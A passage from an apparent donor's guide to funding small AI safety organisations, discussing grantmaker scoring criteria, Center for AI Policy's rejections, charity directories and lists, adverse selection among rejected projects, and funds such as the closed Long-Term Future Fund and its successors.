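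Jason also suggested that evaluation tends to work well when charities have a track record, when their work and their field are stable enough for a review to stay valid for a few years, and when the best charities have funding gaps that nobody else would fill. He thought longtermist charities met these conditions much less often than others. An evaluator could still use the conditions to decide where to start. For example, a training programme that has taught similar cohorts for years is more promising to evaluate than a research group founded last spring, even if the research group is the better donation.

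### The project and the person

In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Sophie Kim (2026) says a grantmaker has to decide whether a project is worth doing and whether the applicant is the right person to do it. Kim set out this test while working on a course in AI safety grantmaking for the training organisation BlueDot. To assess the project, the grantmaker asks how much it would contribute to the funder's goals, why it would be most likely to fail, and in which circumstances it would do harm. To assess the applicant, the grantmaker considers their competence and how strongly former colleagues recommend them.

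Kim wants funders to judge a project separately from the person who would run it. The people who best understand what the field lacks usually have important jobs they don't want to leave, and they may not be good at running projects. An ordinary application requires one person to both identify the need and run the project. Kim's example of a different system is the Institute for Progress's Launch Sequence, which pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each idea, then helps find funders and someone to lead the work. A grantmaker who already believes in the project only has to decide whether a candidate can run it, which Kim considers much easier.

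The test can stop a donor from funding a weak project because its founder is impressive, or from rejecting a good idea when the problem is the person proposing it. The project and the person are harder to judge separately once the work begins. If a team has to abandon its plan after six months because AI has advanced, it will need the strategic judgement that Kim would leave to someone else.

A commenter, damc4, also doubted the evidence used to judge people, arguing that referees have little reason to be frank and that someone who worked with an applicant on software may not know how the applicant would do as a founder. damc4 would rather make small grants to many projects than a large one to an applicant with good credentials, or else pay people after they have done good work, because good work is easier to recognise once it is done.

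After talking with grantmakers, Kim had the impression that the major funders had no explicit written strategy to judge proposals against. If that's right, two grantmakers at the same funder could both apply the test carefully and still disagree about a project's value because they have different ideas of what the funder is trying to achieve.

### The case for written scores

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe (not the Jason in Eevee's thread) argued that funders working on existential risk didn't seem to have any formal criteria for choosing grants. He led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strong AI safety laws. Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures had all declined to fund CAIP, and it closed that year.

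He began by using LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies to take a census of AI safety grantmakers at those four funders and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found nobody who had previously made grants at a traditional foundation. The closest were a former head of fundraising, three people who had worked at mainstream charities for a few years and two who had done so briefly. Carl Robichaud of Longview had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but he did not work on AI safety.

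A companion count of political experience gave half a point to each possible expert in political advocacy and 0.15 to anyone with a little experience. One definite expert, five possible ones and ten people with a little experience added up to the equivalent of five experts. A similar calculation gave 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocate. The ratio depends on these weights. If the five possible experts count fully as advocates, it falls to 16.5 researchers against 7.5 advocates, still more than two to one.

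He thought this might explain why funders supported about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI governance. Grantmakers from research backgrounds may find research easier to appreciate, and some of the researchers are their friends. That is plausible, but the ratios aren't enough to establish it, because a funder that sincerely believes research matters more would also hire researchers as grantmakers and fund more of them.

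He based his alternative on five years at HomeBase, an organisation that managed yearly competitions for homelessness grants in about thirty counties in the western United States. The funder announced its goals, budget and timetable, explained how it would judge applications, and afterwards told every applicant the result and the reasons for it. A programme that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Where numbers weren't available, independent judges followed detailed descriptions of what earned a point. HomeBase averaged the judges' scores and then published the ranking.

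Federal law required this procedure, but he said that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations regarded it as normal. He gave several reasons for copying it in AI safety:

- It makes grantmakers decide what they care about before they meet an applicant they like. A grantmaker who wants to favour a friend then has to write down something false, and most people who work for charities hate doing that.
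- Applicants can see what the funder wants. He said that if he had known the donors' expectations in 2023, he might have refused their money or changed CAIP's plans.
- Outsiders can criticise the weights. He objected, for example, to a disability charity, Ability Central, that gave five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project was needed.

He would let grantmakers overrule the total as long as they explained why. He thought the cost would be small. He estimated that Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and foundations typically spend 11% to 15% on administration. A twentieth of that administrative spending would be about $600,000 a year, enough for a couple of people to work only on scoring criteria.

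For donors who didn't want to wait for the big funders, he suggested hiring an analyst for three months at about $50,000. He thought this could start to make sense for someone with $100,000 to give, if it led to a grant that did twice as much good per dollar. That donor would only break even, because half the money would go to the analyst. With $500,000 to give, an improvement of about 11% would cover the cost.

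### What the rejection letters show

Green-Lowe published the letters he had received, so readers can judge part of his complaint. In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but said their counterfactual effect didn't clear an especially high bar for lobbying groups. Its reasons included doubts about CAIP's political skill and a lobbying record it considered too weak. It didn't say where the bar was, how it had measured political skill, or how CAIP compared with other groups. Green-Lowe could match parts of the letter to the published considerations on theory of change, track record and cost-effectiveness, but found nothing in it on strategic judgement, risks or scale.

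The other letters were less detailed. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection and said it had too many applications to give feedback. One recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said.

His claim that AI governance applications are assessed without formal criteria is a little too strong, because Open Philanthropy had criteria and the Long-Term Future Fund had scores. But he couldn't find a funder that combined the two, with points for each criterion and a stated way of earning them. A short letter may also rest on a longer analysis, though neither an applicant nor an outside donor can check.

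### How grantmakers answered

Green-Lowe sent a draft to all five funders a week before he published it. Several people corrected details, but he said none of the corrections changed his main point. The grantmakers' objections come from those exchanges, from comments and from older discussions.

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria. The homelessness grants and the foundations Green-Lowe cited are counterexamples, unless the manager doesn't consider them functional. The manager also said that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, which is a better objection to a single scoring sheet. But each manager could still publish their own, as Green-Lowe proposed.

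In an older discussion, a manager of the same fund compared the work to investing in start-ups and rejected any simple scoring system. The manager preferred to work out what was important in the world and then judge whether a particular plan would succeed. Different plans require different evidence, so a fixed list would miss what mattered most about each. The manager conceded that applicants would find such decisions harder to predict, but thought they would be less tempted to chase prestige or tailor their proposals to a checklist. The manager also expected to learn from seeing which predictions came true. Outsiders can learn from them too only if someone publishes the predictions.

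Another grantmaker feared that a group scored on meetings with Congress would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings too. He compared this with restaurant inspections, where the easiest way to appear to have a clean floor is to clean it. The comparison fits meetings less well, because someone has to judge whether a conversation with a congressional aide was any good, and the score was supposed to limit that kind of personal judgement.

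A commenter on his post argued, as a third objection, that few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that part-timers take just as long to vet, do a fraction of the work and tend to leave sooner. Green-Lowe asked whether experienced grantmakers from ordinary foundations could check budgets, staffing and targets while part-time advisers handled the technical questions. That might work for unsolicited applications. But finding founders is also part of the job, as Hazell points out, and a scoring sheet can only rank applications that have already been written.

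In a discussion of CAIP, a commenter suggested that donors could simply say that other groups did the work better for the money. Green-Lowe replied that he doubted any AI governance donor had more than a "vibes-based metric" for that. At the commenter's request, he had sent a 15-page estimate of the microdooms CAIP averted in March 2024. The commenter seemed to find the work promising but later said he was giving only to animal charities.

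A second commenter, Neel, offered some criteria for judging a group like CAIP. Green-Lowe called them great, and said he would probably have accepted a refusal from a funder who told him whom CAIP had offended, whose access it was using up, or why its proposals were unrealistic, but none had. He believed funders had read far too much into one colleague's loss of interest in the project. Another former staff member gave a more mixed account, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two of its founding team early, and that its own mistakes probably explained more of its trouble than the staff member had once believed.

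CAIP would have been hard to judge with a public scoring system. It could count 406 meetings with congressional staff and three sets of edits that offices had accepted into draft bills. But the most damaging information, if it existed, was about relationships and reputation, and people share that only in private.

Green-Lowe is right that funders could tell applicants much more with little effort, and the grantmakers give no good reason in their replies for keeping the relative importance of their criteria secret. He has less support for his claim that informal methods lead to worse grants. His examples show that other foundations use scores, but he offers no evidence that the projects they choose turn out better. Homelessness programmes also resemble each other, and last year's results are a good guide to next year's. In AI governance, by contrast, grantmakers using a detailed scoring sheet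 might only make the same guesses more consistently.

### One charity, two scores

Suppose a charity drafts AI safety bills and briefs congressional staff. It is two years old, cheap to run and has a convincing plan, but it has achieved little so far and hasn't thought much about how its bills could backfire. Two donors, Ada and Ben, rate it on five of Open Philanthropy's six considerations and give it identical ratings. Ada likes to back promising ideas early, while Ben wants proof and worries about harm. Each will give only to charities that score at least 60 out of 100.

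| Criterion | Rating out of 10 | Ada's weight | Ada's points | Ben's weight | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 8 | 35% | 28 | 10% | 8 |
| Track record | 3 | 10% | 3 | 35% | 10.5 |
| Strategic judgement | 5 | 15% | 7.5 | 15% | 7.5 |
| Handling of risks | 4 | 10% | 4 | 30% | 12 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 9 | 30% | 27 | 10% | 9 |
| Total | | 100% | 69.5 | 100% | 47 |

Ada gives and Ben doesn't. They agree about the charity but differ over how much proof to ask of a young organisation. Without the table, they might have argued about whether the charity was any good. The charity can also use the table to see what would change Ben's decision. If it raised its track record to 6, Ben's total would rise to 57.5, and one more point for its handling of risks would take the total just over his threshold. The same changes would make almost no difference to Ada.

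The ratings still depend on judgement. Someone who doubts that Congress will ever pass a strong AI law might rate the theory of change 4 instead of 8. With that rating, Ada's total would drop to 55.5 and she wouldn't give either. Readers would need the written reason beside the rating to know that the lower number came from a disagreement about politics.

Adding up points also treats harm like any other weakness. Suppose the charity's bills were very likely to backfire and both donors rated its handling of risks at 0. Ada's total would fall by only 4 points, to 65.5, and she would still give, because a low price and an attractive plan would make up for the fact that the project would probably make things worse. She could avoid this by setting a minimum for that row and rejecting any charity below it, whatever its total. Green-Lowe's rule would also prevent the mistake, but only if Ada noticed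 that the total was wrong and overruled it.

### Where the criteria agree

Nearly everyone wants a charity to have a believable theory of change. Open Philanthropy lists it first, and John wants it quantified. Green-Lowe's main complaint about academic papers on AI governance is that nobody can say who will act differently after reading them. CEvans doubted that donors could ever measure a charity's final effect, but still thought it was worth judging how well the charity reasons about its plans.

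The proposals also agree on looking for evidence that a charity's people can do the work. Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Jason and CEvans look at track records. Kim looks at competence and references, which are easier to get for a new organisation than a track record but also easier to inflate.

Open Philanthropy and Kim both ask how a project might do harm. The others give this question less attention, perhaps because several were considering longtermist charities in general. The question belongs on any list of criteria for AI safety charities.

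Several also ask what additional money would do. John wants charities that can absorb millions at a steady rate, Jason looks for gaps that nobody else would fill, and Open Philanthropy compares the budget with the planned work.

The fund manager who rejected scoring still said that competence, track record, a clear case for the project's value and neglect by other funders obviously mattered. These criteria would fit into one of Green-Lowe's scoring sheets, but the manager objected to fixing in advance how much each should count.

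## What do the lists of small organisations tell a donor?

Few people outside the field have heard of the AI safety groups that still want small donations, so a donor looking for them will mostly find lists. The people who make these lists do very different amounts of checking.

### Directories, appeals and one blogger's picks

AISafety.com, which points newcomers to the field's resources, has a map of organisations, programmes and projects. In the version of 25 March 2026, each entry has a category, such as advocacy or empirical research, and a one- or two-sentence description. According to its entry, Luthien is turning AI control (methods for using an AI system safely even if it tries to misbehave) into something companies can use in real products. A donor can learn from this what Luthien does, but not what it spends, what it has achieved or whether it is seeking donations. Being on the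 map isn't a recommendation either, since the map includes OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, which build the technology that many of these donors fear, and a blog whose last post was in 2024.

The same site keeps a database of funders, mainly for people seeking grants. Funders can add themselves, according to *New AI safety funding newsletter*. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is a similar digest that is also meant for donors. Many of its figures are best guesses from public information, and the same money can appear twice if one funder gives through another.

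The newest list, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, November 2026), is an appeal for groups that try to build public support for slowing AI down. The groups wrote most of the descriptions, and Gates warns that nobody has independently verified the claims and that inclusion doesn't mean endorsement. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area in AI safety. Gates may be right, but a donor would also want the opinion of someone outside grassroots advocacy.

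Manifund's project pages are also written by the people asking for money. The projects range from established training programmes to a travel grant for someone designing "nutrition labels" for AI. Usefully, a donor can also see who else has given and sometimes why. The page for Apart Research, which runs research events and mentoring for newcomers, lists $115,000 from four regrantors, who give away other people's money from budgets Manifund assigns them. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 of it and wrote that hands-on experimentation is probably the best way to do AI safety outreach, so a reader can see which assumption his gift depends on. Many projects have no such comment, which leaves the donor with only the applicant's own case.

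The list that relies most on judgement is by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who began it after his second turn as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 he had struggled to find enough good applications. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes more than twice as many applications in 2024, of consistently higher quality, with nearly all the applicants wanting to expand. The 2025 edition draws on what he learned in two rounds and adds some groups that applied to neither. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists him as one of twelve recommenders, working on one of three tracks, so his was only one view of that year's round.

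Mowshowitz sorts the groups by type of work rather than ranking them, and gives each a confidence level of high, medium or low, where even low is "still high praise". He separately estimates how much money each could use: under about $250,000, up to about $2 million, or more than that. The AI Futures Project, for example, gets high confidence but a funding need of "None Right Now".

A group's absence from his list is hard to interpret. He leaves out, without explanation, groups he thinks would be a poor choice for the next dollar, groups that asked to be left out, groups he has never heard of and groups he didn't have time to consider. He gave low priority to training programmes because he expected other people to fund them. He also asks readers to assume that he gave each group less attention than it should get before a large donation, unless he already knew the group from elsewhere.

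He is open about his conflicts of interest. The list begins with his own organisation, Balsa Research, which works on American shipping law. His top pick overall is Lightcone Infrastructure. It runs the forum LessWrong, where his writing appears, and he has long-standing relationships with everyone involved.

There was no full edition in 2026. Mowshowitz and Chen (2026) published *Giving Tuesday*, a fundraising letter for Balsa, on 1 December. (Chen is Jennifer Chen of Balsa, not Austin Chen of Manifund.) Mowshowitz hadn't had time to renew the list and promised a shorter set of picks instead. A donor who finds the 2025 list is therefore reading judgements at least a year old, some of them from 2024.

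### Twenty hours and thirteen organisations

In 2025 Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours trying to turn this kind of information into recommendations, in *GiveWell for AI safety*. Nottingham set out to compare what an extra donation would do at different non-profits, and hoped that Manifund might publish evaluations as openly as GiveWell did in its early years.

The field had more than 50 organisations, so Nottingham first had to narrow them down. The usual division between technical and governance work seemed unhelpful, because some technical groups and some policy groups are trying to do the same thing. Nottingham sorted them by theory of change instead:

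- Guarding means creating checks so that companies can build or release AI models only when it is safe. It includes technical tests and audits, but also campaigns for a pause or for safety standards.
- Robustness means making the models themselves safer, so that they can pass the checks or operate safely where there are none.
- Facilitating covers other helpful work. Apart Research is one of Nottingham's examples.

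A donor's worldview affects which of these looks best. Someone who thinks strict tests would force AI companies to solve the safety problem themselves has reason to fund guarding. Someone who expects the tests to fail on advanced models, or a new government to scrap them, has more reason to fund robustness. The two can also complement each other, since guarding may give researchers more time and good research may make the checks more effective.

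Nottingham also put robustness groups with a plan for superintelligent AI in a separate category, because a safety method that works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones. Nottingham focused on these groups mainly because outsiders find their work harder to understand and few people seemed to be evaluating it. Those are good reasons for an evaluator to start there, but they don't suggest that these groups are better places to give.

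The search turned up 13 non-profits. Eleven of them accepted donations online, but only six were publicly asking for money:

- the Center for AI Safety
- Simplex
- Orthogonal
- Coordinal Research
- Luthien
- the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL)

Among the organisations making a public appeal for donations, only the Center for AI Safety had ten or more full-time staff. Five others, including Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a way to donate but weren't making a public appeal, so a donate button is a poor sign that a charity needs money.

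Nottingham had come across Coordinal and Luthien only because they had used Manifund, and expected to have missed other organisations. The classification also relied on information that was easy to find online. Redwood was on the list despite its focus on nearer-term systems, because it had published several accounts of how its work might help with superintelligence. A group with the same plans might have been left out if they were harder to find online.

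At this point, Nottingham was "pretty unsure how to rank" the six. The post's table of organisations makes the reason fairly clear. It records whether each group takes online donations, is seeking them, has used Manifund and is small, none of which bears on the quality of its work. Nottingham expected that spending more than 100 hours would have led to quite different conclusions, and some of that time would presumably have gone into reading the research.

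Nottingham could see that Open Philanthropy had funded one of the 13 groups, Timaeus, several months after Timaeus received a start-up grant through Manifund. But even with more time, Nottingham couldn't have found out why Open Philanthropy hadn't funded others on the list, or whether they had even applied. This matters because if the large funders had looked at these groups and said no, perhaps a donor should too.

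To help with this, Nottingham suggested that Manifund's website let experts comment anonymously or choose from short reactions such as "Right idea, wrong team", and let each applicant explain why it hadn't found money elsewhere. Manifund planned to adopt some of the suggestions. It didn't have the staff to evaluate every project itself.

### grantmaking.ai

In 2026, *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a more ambitious version of the same idea, a public database of projects that aim to reduce existential risk from AI. A small team led by the software developer Matt Brooks is building it. The individual donor Anton Makiievskyi funds the work, and Austin Chen advises. The team describes the database as a combination of Crunchbase (a database of start-up companies) and GiveWell.

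The Crunchbase half consists of profiles, which the team first fills in from public sources. The organisation or researcher can then claim the profile and add what outsiders rarely know, such as how many months their money will last, how much they are trying to raise and which other funders are considering them. Donors would then not have to email every charity to ask whether it still needs money, which the team names as one of the main obstacles for new funders. This depends on charities keeping their profiles up to date, and they have more reason to do so when they are short of money than after a large grant.

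The other half consists of opinions on the profiled projects. Experienced reviewers publish their top picks with reasons, and anyone can comment on or endorse a project. The team wants a donor with $500,000 to be able to find 15 projects that still need money and that several people the donor trusts consider excellent. Unlike GiveWell, grantmaking.ai doesn't employ researchers to study each project to a common standard. The opinions available to a donor depend on who chooses to comment, and a project may have no endorsements because it is weak or because nobody has read its profile.

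To test the platform, the team launched a round of small grants on 29 June 2026. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which the team thinks are too small for large funders to evaluate efficiently. The reviewers were Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, who disputed that there was a shortage of grantmakers. Applicants had two weeks to qualify for priority review, and the team aimed to decide on all applications by 28 July. Individuals could apply without a legal entity. Successful applicants had to promise short public updates every quarter.

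The team set aside $100,000 of the million for the best commenters to give away. The remaining $900,000 would cover 18 grants at the maximum size or 180 at the minimum. If the round went well, the team hoped to give about $1 million a month, or $12 million a year. That would be just over 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to move from Good Ventures to AI projects in 2026, but it could make a large difference to independent researchers and new groups.

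A commenter called Chris asked how much the team had analysed the possible harms of giving everyone in the field a public profile. The team acknowledged that poor reviews might steer money to projects that make things worse, that public criticism could hurt people and projects, and that applicants might learn to game the platform or endorsements could become a popularity contest. They also said a clearer public picture of the field might help people who want to attack it. They considered these risks manageable "with effort and iteration", and said anyone who didn't want a profile could stay out.

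The team hadn't decided how to handle negative comments. One option was to show them only to verified funders. That would protect small groups from public embarrassment, but ordinary donors would see the praise without the criticism. The first round had a similar arrangement, in which funders could ask the team for access to private comments from reviewers and other funders.

Another commenter worried that reviewers would follow the first few opinions or a famous name, and suggested collecting everyone's initial view privately. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. So when a profile has three endorsements, two of the reviewers might have been persuaded by the first.

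Nobody seems to have published a write-up of how the round went since the announcement. A list of grants would show whether the team had met its deadline, but learning whether the projects were any good would take longer. The quarterly updates could help if someone compares them with what the reviewers expected.

### What a refusal says about a project

Nottingham's worry about the large funders is called adverse selection. Projects still seeking money tend to be worse than average because informed funders have already turned many of them down. Mowshowitz makes the same point about his own list. The obvious choices are probably getting funded, so the well-documented projects that remain are the ones other people didn't fund enough.

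An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a funder looks at 100 projects, of which 30 are good. It backs 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, so it funds 24 good projects and 14 bad ones. Only 6 of the 62 projects it rejects are good. A donor who picks at random from the rejected projects therefore has about a 10% chance of choosing a good one, compared with 30% when picking from all 100.

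Now suppose there are another 100 projects that the funder never assessed, and that 30 of these are also good. A donor browsing a list sees all 162 unfunded projects together, of which 36, or about 22%, are good. The last column of the table assumes that the donor then checks each project exactly as accurately as the funder.

| Projects | Number | Good ones | Share that are good | Share good among those that pass the donor's check |
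|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assessed | 100 | 30 | 30% | 63% |
| Assessed and rejected | 62 | 6 | 10% | 30% |
| All unfunded projects | 162 | 36 | 22% | 53% |

A donor who picks a rejected project after doing as much work on it as the funder did has only a 30% chance of success, the same as choosing at random from the original 100. The same work on projects nobody has assessed gives a 63% chance. Finding out whether a funder has already considered a project may therefore be more useful than spending another evening reading its proposal.

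The donor may do worse than the table suggests, because the final column assumes that the donor and the funder make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same impressive proposal or the same referee, they will tend to be wrong about the same projects, so a second check adds less.

The same assumption can make repeated refusals look far worse than they are. Four funders declined to support the Center for AI Policy. If each had been as accurate as the funder in the example and had judged independently, the chance that it was a good project would have been about one in 600. That figure isn't credible, because grantmakers know each other and hear the same gossip. A donor may learn little more from four refusals than from one. Funders may also share a view of what counts as good, so a donor who thinks they undervalue lobbying has less reason to be put off when they refuse to fund it.

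How much a donor can learn from a refusal also depends on how much money the funder had. Suppose a funder can afford only 6 of the 100 projects and picks 6 good ones. Then 24 of the 94 it rejects are good, or about 26%, compared with 30% of all 100. Scott Alexander's own programme, ACX Grants, which supports many causes besides AI safety, is in roughly this position. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he reported funding 42 of 654 applications, or about 6%. He said he had turned down many great ideas because he lacked the money, had a complicated conflict of interest or couldn't evaluate them deeply enough. In *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), he said he had passed on several AI alignment proposals because he hadn't been able to evaluate them fully.

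Worrying about adverse selection can also lead funders to reject good projects. *ACX Grants Results* describes an earlier round in which some of Alexander's reviewers recommended rejecting applicants who otherwise looked amazing. They reasoned that a capable applicant would know of a more suitable funder and would be using Alexander as a backup. If that funder said yes, the applicant wouldn't need his money, and if it said no, that was strong evidence against the project. Alexander had no idea whether funding really works like this. But if every funder reasoned this way, one mistaken refusal could leave a good project without funding.

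A failed application is also weaker evidence against a project when money is scarce, as it was in mid-2023, because many good applications fail then. One reply in the discussion of the grantmaking.ai round described 2026 as having plenty of funding but too few great applicants. A project that can't find money in those conditions looks more suspicious, unless funders haven't had time to look at it.

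### Good charities that are short of money

Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, posting as lukeprog, listed reasons why good groups have funding gaps, and most of them don't count against the group. For example, it may be waiting for a decision or want a wider range of funders.

Muehlhauser guessed that one of his four reasons applied to many of the groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest batch of grants. Only one of the reasons is an unfavourable judgement, that extra money would do less good than Coefficient Giving requires, and it isn't a judgement of the organisation as a whole. A group waiting for a decision belongs with the unassessed projects in the example above, at least as far as its latest plans are concerned.

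Muehlhauser says Coefficient Giving can't investigate every grantee's new funding needs every few months, so delays are likely. Julian Hazell, the former grantmaker there, had the impression in June 2026 that funders across the field were investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier. If he's right, more projects should get a decision, but other donors will learn less from each one.

Some groups are short of money because the largest funder doesn't pay for their kind of work. Benjamin Todd, who had been a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, set this out that year. He estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work. He also listed areas that it wasn't funding at the time, or wasn't funding fully:

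- Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. He thought there were probably more than 20.
- Foundations can't pay for political campaigns.
- Open Philanthropy judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means to be an agent, to be below its standard.
- Technical non-profits did get money but were probably underfunded, partly because Open Philanthropy had found it difficult over the previous few years to hire people for this area.

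Todd guessed that many of the affected organisations had access to only about a quarter of the available funding. He thought they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get a grant in the round he worked on. If an ordinary project needed to do 10 units of good per dollar to be funded, a project in a neglected area would have needed to do between 15 and 30. One that did 14 would have been rejected even though it was better than some funded projects. A donor who knew this could have found good projects among the rejected ones, although Todd described his own examples as worth considering, not as a blanket recommendation.

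Some of this has changed, as he expected. Todd suggested giving more to METR, MATS and Tarbell, among others. Alexander still thought in 2026 that all three could use more, but by then Coefficient Giving had funded nearly all the groups he named. It also advises other funders, some with billions of dollars to give, so a group that Good Ventures won't support may still get money from one of them.

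The limits on subject matter are harder to check. *An update from Good Ventures* confirmed that the foundation didn't plan to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, and said it didn't expect to withdraw from an entire focus area in the near term. Muehlhauser, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, rejected a claim that Good Ventures avoided policy work even slightly to the right of centre. The foundation had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, but the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift. Muehlhauser's four reasons from 2026 don't mention excluded subjects. A donor interested in one of these areas would do better to ask a charity what it has recently heard from Coefficient Giving than to rely on a list from 2024.

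### What being on a list establishes

A listing shows at least that a group existed when someone wrote the entry, and how the group describes its work. A pick by Mowshowitz or a grant from a Manifund regrantor also shows that someone with relevant knowledge thought the group was worth supporting. For a few projects, FutureSearch has also forecast whether anyone will use the results. None of this shows that the work lowers the risk from AI or that the group still needs the money.

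The second question is easier to answer, but the answer changes quickly. In 2025 Nottingham found that Transluce wasn't publicly seeking donations and had no way to accept them online. By the end of July 2026 it was asking for nearly $2 million. Nottingham also listed the AI Futures Project and the Center for AI Policy as raising money. Later in 2025, Mowshowitz reported that the AI Futures Project had enough funding and the Center for AI Policy had closed.

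Even people writing at about the same time can give different impressions. In 2024 Michael Dickens thought the Center for AI Safety was good but not short of funds, while Todd thought it could use more. Both may have been right, since almost any organisation can find a use for more money. A donor would need to know what the centre planned to do with it, which they couldn't learn from a confidence level or a "yes" in a column headed "seeking donations".

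Appearing on several lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who made them often know each other or are the same people. Kidd and Leech gave to Apart Research as regrantors on Manifund and then reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai, where Manifund's founder is an adviser. Kidd also runs MATS, whose former participants may well be among the applicants. A donor who finds a project praised in both places should check who praised it before counting this as two independent opinions.

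Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, shows donors who has already funded a group but not who refused. On grantmaking.ai, a charity can say which other funders are considering it, but the charity writes that part of the profile itself. Donors can ask the charity where else it applied, what it heard back and what has changed since. The answers matter because a charity that never applied elsewhere would look the same on a map as one that a funder rejected after asking for its accounts.

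## Can a donor hand the choice to someone else?

A donor without time to question charities can leave the choice to a fund, an adviser or a regrantor. For small donors worried about AI, the best-known option was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It closed in 2026 and, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, no longer accepts donations or applications.

### The fund that closed and the fund that replaced it

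The LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that ran it. The average grant was about $42,000. The fund relied mainly on part-time managers who spent most of their working week running organisations or doing safety research. One of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that this was because full-time grantmakers rarely have the deep subject knowledge needed to back a promising idea other people overlook.

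The manager gives several reasons for closing the fund. Other funders now make many of the same kinds of grant, and the managers had found work that seemed more valuable. Friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism was another reason. Some of the grants the manager was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics, and were legally complex or put the centre's reputation at risk. Over time, the manager began to consider only grants the centre could comfortably handle. Donors who chose the fund for its managers' judgement would have had trouble seeing this from outside.

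Applicants complained instead about speed and reliability. A former manager admits in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that both declined as applications and grants multiplied, but had no particular reason to think that the quality of the fund's decisions had fallen.

When the fund closed, it had about $3.7 million left. The managers decided to spend about $2.8 million on existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and to give the remaining $0.9 million or so to a successor with a new team. They had sensible reasons, but the donors had given the money to the original team.

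The successor is the Transformative AI Fund. Its head, Lowe Lundin, used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis and works on the fund full-time, which is the opposite of the LTFF's approach. The fund accepts gifts of any size. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and go to people starting something new. It plans to publish quarterly reports that explain some representative grants and include confidential grants only in the totals. EA Funds promised the first report by the end of 2026 and asked donors to judge the fund by its reports, not by the launch announcement.

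A new donor can't rely on the LTFF's record to judge the new fund. The manager who announced the LTFF's closure thinks that record mostly reflects particular people's judgement, which is why the new fund has a different name. The new fund also expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few big successes making up for the rest. Its first few reports could show whether the team is prompt and explains itself well, but it will take years to find out whether the team can spot the big successes.

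Donors who trusted the old managers can follow some of them to the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where they plan to keep making grants part-time. The ARM Fund promises to pass on the full value of each donation apart from payment fees. Donors should check who will legally receive the money, because the donation page, *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, lists Lightcone Infrastructure as the fund's host in one place and a different charity, Effective Ventures, as the recipient elsewhere.

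### Advisers and regrantors

Longview Philanthropy draws up individual giving plans for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. For everyone else it runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which favours projects whose value is easy to explain to many kinds of donor. That makes its choices easier to check but rules out some unusual or politically awkward work. According to *Funding*, AISafety.com's list of funders, Longview's grants cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. Founders Pledge also has a fund for catastrophic risks in general. A donor who wants to fund only AI work can ask either organisation how much of the donation would go to it.

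Coefficient Giving runs a separate fund for each subject and invites donors who give more than $250,000 a year to join. These donors benefit from the field's largest collection of private information, but they rely on the same staff who choose grants for Good Ventures, so they need to know whether their money pays for anything that Good Ventures wouldn't. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the AI grants it recommends to outside donors do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal spending, because outsiders can support work that Good Ventures can't or won't. Since Coefficient Giving is looking for such donors, they could ask its staff which of these grants would be made without their money.

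Manifund lets individual regrantors back projects without persuading a committee. Because the gifts are public, a small donor can copy a regrantor's choices without giving the regrantor any money. The weakness is that each grant depends on what one person knows and whom that person has met.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the most elaborate method, called the "S-Process" (the S is for "simulation"). Its grant recommendations go mainly to one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka developed the process, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

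An applicant usually first needs a small advance, called a speculation grant, from someone whom Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund has chosen. Recommenders can add applications without an advance, but the fund says that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one.

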